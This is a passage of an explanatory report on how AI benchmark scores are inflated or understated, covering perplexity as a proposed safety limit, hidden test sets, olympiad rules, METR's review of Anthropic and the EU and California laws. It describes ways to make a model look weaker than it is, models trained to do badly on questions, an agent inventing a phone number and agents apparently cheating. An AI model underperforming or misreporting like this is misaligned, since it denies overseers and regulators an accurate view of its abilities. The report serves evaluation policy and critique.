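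The case shows that a developer can have strong reasons to look for a dangerous ability and report it, but cybersecurity is a special case because it has customers on the defending side. A bank will pay for a model that can break into its systems so that it can repair them before an attack. It is much harder to think of a customer who would be impressed by a model's ability to help design a pathogen or avoid its own monitors. In those areas, the incentive to test weakly is probably stronger, and there is less outside testing to reveal weak tests. Advertising also works against accuracy, because a developer that gains from seeming dangerous has less reason to mention curl.

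### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which needs no elicitation, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems could become, with safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

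Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The tester shows it a passage one token at a time and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and the perplexity is e raised to that number. Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4 and the log-perplexity is 1.39. On average the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. Its perplexity is 2.52 and its log-perplexity is 0.92.

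overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a machine-written summary, lists some of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model at 0.76. The numbers look small because most tokens in a text are easy to guess, and progress comes from the hard ones.

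The result doesn't depend on the quality of the prompts, the number of attempts or whether the model reasons step by step. OpenAI also used text from its own private code, which a rival's model is unlikely to have seen. For a safety limit, these are advantages over a test that a developer can run half-heartedly.

Comparing perplexity between companies is harder because their models split text into tokens differently, which alone can change the figure. If one model treats "unhappy" as a single token and assigns it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. If another splits it into "un" and "happy" and assigns each 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although both models gave the whole word the same probability. Testers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that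 OpenAI hadn't done so when it changed its token system between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but still considers the measure useful, mainly for following one company's models over time.

It is also hard to know where to set a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. Some observers suspect that part of the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement, since OpenAI tested on code and recent models train on more of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, also pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would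 appear at which level.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures, called perplexity an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures. However, Kaplan saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on perplexity.

Perplexity measures only the results of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and does not capture the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same perplexity, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower perplexity than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before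 o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, makes the same point with GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal perplexity but scored 22 points apart.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Ivanov used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to fit a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's general index from its perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so 52% of their progress would have continued under a limit. If this holds for leading commercial models, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

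That might be worth having, as Ivanov says, but the estimate is probably too optimistic for a limit that companies had to obey. It describes a period when they were free to improve both pretraining and reinforcement learning. If pretraining were capped, they would move money and staff to reinforcement learning, and progress there could speed up.

Kaplan also objects to this shift, for reasons of safety as well as speed. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to teach a model to behave in ways its developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for it, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit meant to make AI safer could therefore push companies towards the riskier method. Anthropic is OpenAI's main rival and has its own preferred policies, but it had little to gain from admitting that its training had caused problems.

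### Making a model look weaker

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a developer could make its perplexity worse on purpose, at almost no cost and without weakening the model. The usual problem with benchmarks is the opposite, that developers inflate their scores. Worsening a result is easier than improving one, because improvement is limited by the developer's model, money and shortcuts.

Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, and so assigns zero probability to any token that contains one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model has infinite perplexity on any text with a Z in it, even though it could be excellent at everything else.

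A more discreet method would be to take a tenth of the probability from each prediction and spread it evenly over all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. The most likely token would stay the most likely, so a model that always picks it would give the same answers. Its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.1 (−ln 0.9 = 0.105). At OpenAI's recent pace, that would hide eight months of progress, and the developer could reverse the change after the measurement.

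An inspector with full access to the model would notice such crude tricks. It would be harder to object if a company left most computer code out of pretraining and taught the model to code later. The model would do badly on a perplexity test made of code, and the company could say, perhaps truthfully, that this was a better way to train. Goodhart's law applies here too, but the gamed score understates the model's capability. The public would then underestimate the model, which is more dangerous when the score determines what safeguards are required.

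Kaplan suggested that developers should also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people are worried about, but unlike perplexity, each depends on how hard the tester tries. A developer could lower the scores by using a poor harness, allowing few attempts or training the model to do badly on certain questions. Perplexity and ability tests together would be harder to game than either alone, because a model with high perplexity and excellent results in use would look suspicious. That check works only if someone other than the developer compares the two.

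### The AGI clause

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest outside investor, used to contain a threshold that OpenAI had reason to reach early. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so declaring that AGI had been achieved would benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense. OpenAI's board would make that decision. The company's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which no benchmark measures.

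The companies tried to make this less arbitrary. In December 2024 The Information reported that they had agreed on a financial definition of AGI: systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit. It would be hard to pass this test by training a model on similar questions, but the test measures commercial success, so a very profitable search engine could pass without being AGI, and a brilliant system that its owner gave away free would fail.

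A new agreement in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. It also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032, including models developed after AGI, so the declaration mattered less. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would still have ended once the panel verified AGI. In April 2026 the companies removed that condition, and OpenAI now pays the share until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technological progress.

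Those payments therefore did not change when Brockman told journalists five months later that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the original contract, a formal declaration by the board could have ended Microsoft's access to the new technology. With billions of dollars at stake, the two companies had chosen a date and a sum of money, which neither could dispute or prepare for, instead of a test of whether AGI had arrived.

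## Test and contest rules meant to resist targeting

OpenAI and Microsoft could replace a test of AGI with a date, but a customer choosing a model still needs to know what it can do. People who run benchmarks and contests can make scores harder to inflate by hiding the questions or even the types of task, restricting how entrants compete, or requiring them to disclose more. Each rule stops only some ways of raising a score, and most make a test more expensive or harder for outsiders to check.

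### Hidden questions

A hidden test set is a set of questions that developers can't see before the evaluation. Hiding the questions prevents training on them, at least at first, but outsiders then have to trust whoever wrote them. As a compromise, *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* by Truong, Wang and colleagues proposes keeping a benchmark's content (its questions, answers and scoring rules) secret but publishing its design (the ability it should measure and the evidence that it does so).

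The College Board keeps current questions for the SAT, an American university entrance exam, confidential, but publishes what the exam covers and how well scores predict university grades. Stanford publishes everything in its HELM benchmark, so anyone can train on the questions. Scale AI keeps the questions for its SEAL rankings secret and reveals little about the tasks. If the company that runs such a ranking also sells services to the developers it ranks, secrecy makes favouritism harder to detect.

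Test questions are also harder to keep secret when testing AI models than when testing students. A commercial model runs on its developer's servers, so the tester has to send every question to the company being tested. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to keep the data, but calls its main test set "semi-private" because it expects some leakage. It also replaces the benchmark roughly once a year.

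Comparing scores on public and hidden tasks can reveal overfitting. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives two examples from 2024. One program scored 42% on public tasks and 43% on hidden ones, while another scored 39% on public tasks and only 17% on hidden ones. The second program was probably too closely adapted to the public tasks. ARC Prize now accepts an outside submission on that version of the benchmark only if its two scores are within 10 points.

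ARC Prize also monitors the gap between public and hidden scores, because a shrinking gap could mean that the hidden tasks have leaked. This check stops working as scores approach 100%, because the gap would then shrink even without a leak.

Hidden tasks didn't keep ARC-AGI-3 difficult for long. The benchmark appeared in early 2026, and by mid-November models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. They could have done this without seeing the hidden games. Developers can practise on public games of the same kind, and the models may have become much better at them.

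Keeping a benchmark's questions secret can also hide mistakes in them. OpenAI found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, and FutureHouse found doubtful answers in Humanity's Last Exam, because both could read the tasks. A benchmark's owner could let outside experts read hidden questions in confidence, or publish old questions when it replaces them.

### When hidden questions make a score less accurate

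Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which six developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds, while investors, a regulator and the media react to the results. Language models make the decisions for the developers, investors and regulator. Each competing AI system has six abilities, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. Apart from random error, its score on a benchmark is a weighted sum of them:

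score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆

Here c is the system's level in each ability and w is the weight the benchmark gives that ability. Customers' satisfaction is a similar sum, weighted by what they need. The gap between score and satisfaction shows how far the benchmark misleads the customers it is most relevant to.

When the evaluator hid all its questions, the gap narrowed on 10 of 13 benchmarks. It widened on the other three, Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning, in all ten runs.

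The gaps changed because the hidden questions tested a slightly different mix of abilities from the public ones. Clinical Reasoning mainly tested knowledge, which had 65% of the weight, but its hidden questions gave less weight to knowledge and more to reasoning. Developers had invested more in reasoning than in knowledge because it had more weight across all the benchmarks (about 26% against 16%).

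Suppose only those two abilities count, and a system's level is 0.7 in reasoning and 0.5 in knowledge. With reasoning weighted at 35% and knowledge at 65%, it scores 0.57. If the hidden questions change the weights to 55% and 45%, it scores 0.61. The score was already too high, and it rises further even though neither the system nor customer satisfaction has improved. On most of the other benchmarks, the hidden questions moved weight away from developers' strengths, and scores fell closer to customer satisfaction.

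The problem is therefore hidden questions that are badly matched to the public ones, rather than secrecy. When the hidden questions had the same weights as the public ones, each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce. In runs that used fixed rules instead of language models, 93% to 96% of the change came from scoring the same systems differently, and hardly any from developers changing their behaviour. The simulation is weak evidence about whether secrecy discourages targeting. It also models memorisation, practice on similar questions and mismatched hidden questions as the same change in weights, so it can't separate their effects.

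The result for particular subjects depends on which other benchmarks the simulation includes. In the rule-based runs, the clinical and legal gaps never widened when the starting set included a test of expert knowledge. Dave and colleagues offer these results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards. But a benchmark's owner could already check whether models that have seen neither set of questions rank in the same order on both.

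### Unannounced tasks

Developers can practise for a known type of question even if the questions themselves are hidden. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) considers keeping the types of task secret as well. This addresses the same problem as tune-before-test, but doesn't require the evaluator to train the models.

In one theoretical model, society needs AI to do many tasks, but the evaluator has tests for only some of them. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, developers gain nothing by working on anything else, and no such list can guarantee the best outcome for society. If it instead draws one task at random from a secret list and scores the AI on that alone, a developer does best by preparing for every task it thinks might come up, with more effort on the likelier ones.

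Developers who guess what is on a secret list of tests can end up improving abilities that the evaluator never thought of testing. In the Ferry Test example, suppose the evaluator tests how well models read timetables and tide tables, but not emails. A developer whose customers complain about misread emails may suspect that the list includes an email task, and improve how its model reads them.

Truong and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting model can fall short of the best one for society:

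shortfall ≤ 4 × B × D

B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. D measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the developer's beliefs about the test differ from the tasks' real importance. The shortfall can never exceed B, so this guarantee is useful only when D is below 0.25. A company that believes nobody will test Hungarian still has no reason to improve its model's Hungarian.

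A score based on one task is also too noisy for most buyers. Suppose a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points. Averaging 25 tasks reduces the random error from 30 points to about 6, but it also shows developers 25 times as many tasks in each round. In the paper's model, with 1,000 relevant tasks and a developer who starts with accurate beliefs about them, the maximum shortfall after four rounds is 1.6% of B with one task per round and 36% of B with 25.

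The evaluator can counteract this by continually adding kinds of task it had missed, for example after users complain. New questions of the old kinds aren't enough, because developers can still specialise in those kinds. Truong and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with partly artificial data based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the 57-subject test, so nobody yet knows whether real companies would respond as the model predicts.

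There is some evidence that narrow preparation fails on unfamiliar tasks. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Keeping a benchmark's task types secret conflicts with publishing its design. An evaluator could announce that a test covers office work without listing the jobs, but a law firm would struggle to judge whether the score was relevant to legal work.

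### Rules for AI entrants at an olympiad

A yearly contest provides questions that no model has seen. Vals AI tests models on olympiad problems from three years, including 2026 problems that came out after developers had trained the models. Gemini 4 Argon got full marks on the 2026 set, so it can't have relied on memorised solutions. A lower score on the 2026 problems would be harder to interpret, because they were the hardest for many of the models.

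The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a contest for students, created a separate track for AI models at its August 2026 event in Astana. Its rules address several of the arguments that followed the 2025 mathematical olympiad. Entrants receive three problems on each of two days and have six hours to submit solutions through Kaggle, which scores them in the same software environment. People may start a model and restart failed services but may not correct its work. Entrants must declare whether the model used the internet, several agents or human-written prompts, and IOAI expects them to publish the cost and number of tokens.

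An organisation may enter up to three models in IOAI, but only one can be an internal model that the public can't use. IOAI ranks internal models but gives them no awards, because the jury can't independently reproduce their results. A company therefore couldn't win an official gold medal with a model it doesn't intend to sell, although it could still advertise the ranking.

IOAI planned to release only percentiles, not each model's scores. A percentile is a poor guide to ability, because the best of ten models gets the same rank whether it solves every problem or only one. The rules also allow only IOAI to compare models with human contestants. This restriction could prevent misleading claims like the one about GPT-4 and the bar exam, if companies follow it.

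The jury uses public information and whatever companies disclose in confidence to verify entries, and marks the ones it has verified. Its members are the student contest's jury and, subject to approval, up to one representative from each entrant. These representatives can propose decisions about a contest their employers have entered, but the organisers make the binding decisions. That is a reasonable safeguard, although an entirely independent jury would be better.

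An organisation can enter its first model for free, and sponsors can enter two for free. Each additional model costs €25,000, so an ordinary entrant would pay €50,000 to enter three. This is a small expense for a large AI company, but it might stop a university from entering a second model. The limit of three models does more than the fee to prevent selective reporting. If three models are equally good, the best score will average about 0.85 standard deviations above their true level, compared with about two for the best of Meta's 27 variants on Chatbot Arena.

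Entrants may submit up to 50 solutions to each problem, which could bring back some of that advantage if they can see the scores and keep the best. Kaggle contests usually deal with this by using separate hidden data for the final ranking. The rules also don't limit preparation, so a company can spend months training a model on past olympiad tasks. Entrants have to declare what a model used during the contest, but they don't have to disclose its training data.

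### What to report with a score

ARC Prize plots scores against cost per task, which lets buyers see how much a few more points would cost. But the dollar cost can change even when the test doesn't. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) put the cost of o3's higher setting at $20,000 per task, over four times ARC Prize's later figure. Publishing the number of tokens as well would let readers recalculate the cost at current prices.

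ARC Prize's spending limit should stop a rich company from winning just by buying more computing power. But the exception for Astra weakened the limit where it matters most, because Astra was the most newsworthy model.

A score should also come with a margin of error. The table format in *AITE Test Results*, a page from the American standards institute NIST, puts a 95% confidence interval beside each score. ARC Prize scores a single run rather than averaging several. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a semi-private set of 120 tasks for ARC-AGI-2. On a set of that size, a score of 95% would have a margin of error of about four points. In November GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, compared with 95.0% for GPT-6, a difference of about one task. Adding the margin would take almost no work and would discourage people from treating such a difference as progress.

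Companies could also publish the score of every variant they tested. Publishing just the number of variants would help, because readers could then estimate how much luck had added to the best score. Either rule would be hard to enforce, since outsiders can't count tests inside a company. Singh and colleagues had to estimate the number of private variants from a sample of contests on the arena.

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, which tasks they removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, and the checks for leaked questions. If some tasks are more reliable than others, the developer should also publish a second score on the more reliable ones.

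The second score, which counts only sound tasks, could change which model a buyer chooses. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, about 200 of which are broken, according to the lower of OpenAI's two counts. Suppose two models each pass 585 tasks and score 80%. If the first passes 475 of the 531 sound tasks and the second passes 425, their scores on those tasks are 89% and 80%. The second matches the first overall only because it passes more of the broken tasks.

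Checks for leakage are hard to interpret. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that compared models' performance on the programming problems most and least similar to their training data. The gaps ranged from 32% to 62.5%, but common problems may also be easier, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap. A footnote saying that a model may have memorised some tasks is even less informative, because readers can't tell how much to subtract from its score.

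Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its own "Expert-SWE" test without describing the tasks or how it had checked them. An audit trail takes a lot of work. Five engineers had to review each suspicious task in SWE-Bench Pro. But companies that can afford to train these models also have the money to check the tests they use to advertise them.

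### What Chatbot Arena and ARC Prize changed

Chatbot Arena updated its policy after the Llama 4 dispute, as Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports. After the study by Singh and colleagues, Arena also promised to state openly that companies may test several variants and to identify retired models. If more than ten models had been in private testing at the same time, it would label their scores provisional until they had received 2,000 new votes after release.

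By April 2026 the arena had a public record of changes to its method and a list of retired models, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). It now marks the scores of every released model it first tested anonymously as preliminary, but the policy requires only "enough" new votes instead of 2,000. The rule that an early-release model must match the public version would have prevented Meta's misleading announcement.

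Companies can still withdraw private variants that do badly, but once the arena starts testing a public model, it publishes the score even if the company objects. The arena also still gives developers conversations from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models. Its rules therefore work fairly well against companies advertising one model and releasing another, but do much less about unequal opportunities to practise.

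ARC Prize launched a verification programme in November 2025, almost a year after the o3 announcement. Under the programme, it recognises only scores from its own tests on hidden tasks, and a panel of academics reviews its methods. In the launch announcement, ARC Prize complained that organisations used inconsistent scores in product launches and fundraising, but it didn't mention o3, so the dispute over o3 may not have prompted the programme. It also reported donations from five AI companies.

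The panel reviews the general policy, not individual results. ARC Prize promises to publish a new model's results within 30 days of its release, whatever a sponsor wants, and it can ban a developer that targets the hidden tasks. It tests commercial services only from companies that earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with so many paying customers needs a model that is good at more than puzzles. The theory is plausible, but the rule excludes small companies. They can post scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most results are self-reported.

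ARC Prize's policy doesn't require the tested and released versions of a model to be identical, even though the o3 case showed why this matters. ARC Prize originally tested models on ARC-AGI-3 only with its standard harness, but it now also reports scores with a developer's own memory features, under a separate label. However, its summary page of results still lists scores from both harnesses in one column, which makes it easy to repeat the misleading comparison OpenAI made at Astra's launch.

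### Single demonstrations on long tasks

Some milestones are one-off demonstrations, such as an agent building a large piece of software, with no set of questions to hide and no ranking to correct. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for running and reporting them. Under these rules, testers should state what ability the task is meant to show, record every time a person helps, report the cost and publish the agent's logs. They should also rehearse the test beforehand and watch for problems while it runs.

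Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to build and submit a breathing-exercise app, and Apple approved it ten days later. The total cost was about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Announcing either figure alone would have been misleading.

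People intervened five times. Apple's rules or a software crash made four of these interventions necessary, and the fifth came when the agent couldn't find login details it already had. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, and the finished app had a sound switch that did nothing. Reporting only that the app was published would have left out all of this.

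In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) compares the announcement with these rules. Google gave the exact cost and the number of tokens, but the "single prompt" was thousands of lines long, and the agents had apparently cheated in an earlier run. Simple operating systems are common student projects, and Google didn't release the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the agents had copied.

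One success, even a well-documented one, does not show how often an agent succeeds. An agent that completes a task only 5% of the time can still succeed on its first attempt, and a developer could make many attempts and call the failures rehearsals. Kapoor and colleagues disclosed their two rehearsals and stopped both before submitting an app. They recommend reporting success rates where possible, but a rule requiring testers to publish the number of full attempts would be clearer. Their method is also too expensive to repeat often, and chance differences between runs make it unsuitable for ranking models. It is better for showing that something is possible.

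### Which rules address which route

| Remedy | Training on the test set | Training on the test task | Selective reporting | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden questions | Prevents it until the questions leak | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Unannounced tasks | Prevents it while the tasks stay secret | Discourages it if developers expect a wide range of tasks | No effect | Makes task-specific harnesses less useful |
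| Tune-before-test | Not its purpose | Reduces the advantage | No effect | No effect |
| IOAI's contest rules | Prevent it by using new problems | No effect | Limit each organisation to three models | Set a time limit and require disclosure of tools |
| Scores published with costs | No effect | No effect | No effect | Show how much the developer spent |
| Every variant published | No effect | No effect | Exposes it, if companies are honest | Exposes it only if companies include every setting |
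| Margins of error | No effect | No effect | Show when a lead could be luck, but don't correct for selection | No effect |
| Ganhotra's audit trail | Helps detect it | Little effect | Adds a score on the sounder tasks | No effect |
| Arena's rule on identical versions | No effect | No effect | Stops a company from advertising one version and releasing another | No effect |
| Rules for single demonstrations | Logs may reveal copying | Little effect | Help only if testers publish every attempt | Show the cost and any human help |

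## Independent evaluators, disclosure duties and the law

Leaderboard operators can refuse to list a score, but they can't make a company hand over its other test runs or fine it for a misleading launch post. Governments can do both, and they can also pay for tests that no company has a reason to fund. So far they have used these powers mainly on dangerous abilities. The laws that apply to an inflated score in an advertisement are mostly older advertising and fraud laws, which regulators have used mainly against small companies.

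### Evaluators who depend on permission

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, is a taxpayer-funded part of the government's technology department. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the standards institute NIST. Both began without any legal power to demand access to a model, so they rely on agreements with developers, who often let them test a model before its release. A company that disliked the results could stop cooperating. The two bodies publish some findings and share others only with the developer.

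The American centre doesn't need permission to test models that anyone can download. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones and found that DeepSeek's were behind in performance, cost and security. The finding may well be right, but public funding doesn't make an evaluator neutral about everything. The centre's parent department also promotes exports of American technology, so the department had an interest in that result.

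Non-profit evaluators such as METR rely mainly on donations. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, while Anthropic kept the right to require redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

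Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two have partnered since December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers. An evaluator that earns money from a model's success has a reason to judge the model leniently, even if it doesn't depend on that income.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

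*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives the results of METR's first long stay. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the increase came from AI doing the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

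METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

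When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. To choose between these explanations, METR would have to know how the other companies prepare for tests. Its team worked inside Anthropic for this assessment but had no access to the other companies, so it couldn't settle how much test preparation had affected the comparison.

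Access to the private report did let METR catch a public statement that was true but uninformative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research, but not yet twofold. The private report gave a central estimate just below two, with the caveat that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic had some reason for caution because it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but nobody without the private report could have known how close the figure was to two.

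METR has also disagreed with Anthropic about risk. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey about use of the model was too small and its questions too coarse. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

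Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered to its conclusions, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. Bot Mutiny reports that, halfway through, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

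In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it had no authority Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the standards for financial auditors would force METR to withdraw. During the autumn assessment, one METR team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

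METR's published criticism is evidence against the suspicion that friendship with developers would keep it quiet. The complaint that METR lacks authority is much harder to answer. Anthropic could cancel the check on computing power because the check was voluntary, whereas a bank can't cancel its supervision by the government. METR also acknowledges that it might lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

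An evaluator also has to be able to detect a company's attempts to deceive it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge what the redactions concealed. METR said afterwards that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

Financial auditors also have the advantage of accounting rules to check a company against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. They report results on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but outsiders can hardly tell whether training only taught the model to do well on those tests. Giving outsiders more access wouldn't fix this without better tests.

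### European duties and the Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act gives officials some of the authority that METR lacks. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. Eriksson and colleagues, who work for the Commission's research centre, note that these include benchmarks, which are also meant to inform the Act's accuracy requirements for high-risk systems such as medical software.

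Some developers could therefore avoid extra duties if their models score low, but the makers of the leading models could not, because their computing power alone puts them over the threshold.

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes test results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. If a model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it with up-to-date methods, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice finished in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

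The code addresses the fear that companies test half-heartedly for dangerous abilities. Signatories promise to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as realistic attackers could, using tools, extra computing time and further training where necessary. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. They send the full results to the AI Office and publish at most a summary.

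Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

None of these duties is aimed at scores in launch posts. The Commission can fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information, but this rule could apply to an inflated score only in documents that officials had requested, not on the company's website. The documents could still help indirectly, because a company that advertised the best of 27 variants would run a considerable risk if it told the AI Office that it had tested only one.

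People often object that such rules arrive too late. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models more than five years later. ARC-AGI-3 went from unsolved to nearly perfect scores in well under a year. A law that named particular benchmarks would have been useless by the time it took effect. The code of practice partly avoids this problem by requiring methods that are current at the time of testing, but someone must decide what counts as current.

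### State laws in America

Congress has passed no comparable law, though some states have acted on their own. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes federal legislation as largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with stricter duties for those that earn over $500 million a year. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require outside testing, so a developer can report that there was none.

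The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Nothing in the AI Act comes as close to covering a company's publicity. The ban could apply to an announcement that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and in principle to one that exaggerates such a danger to make the model sound impressive. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The ban doesn't cover claims such as Meta's second place on Chatbot Arena or GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on puzzle games, because they don't concern catastrophic risk.

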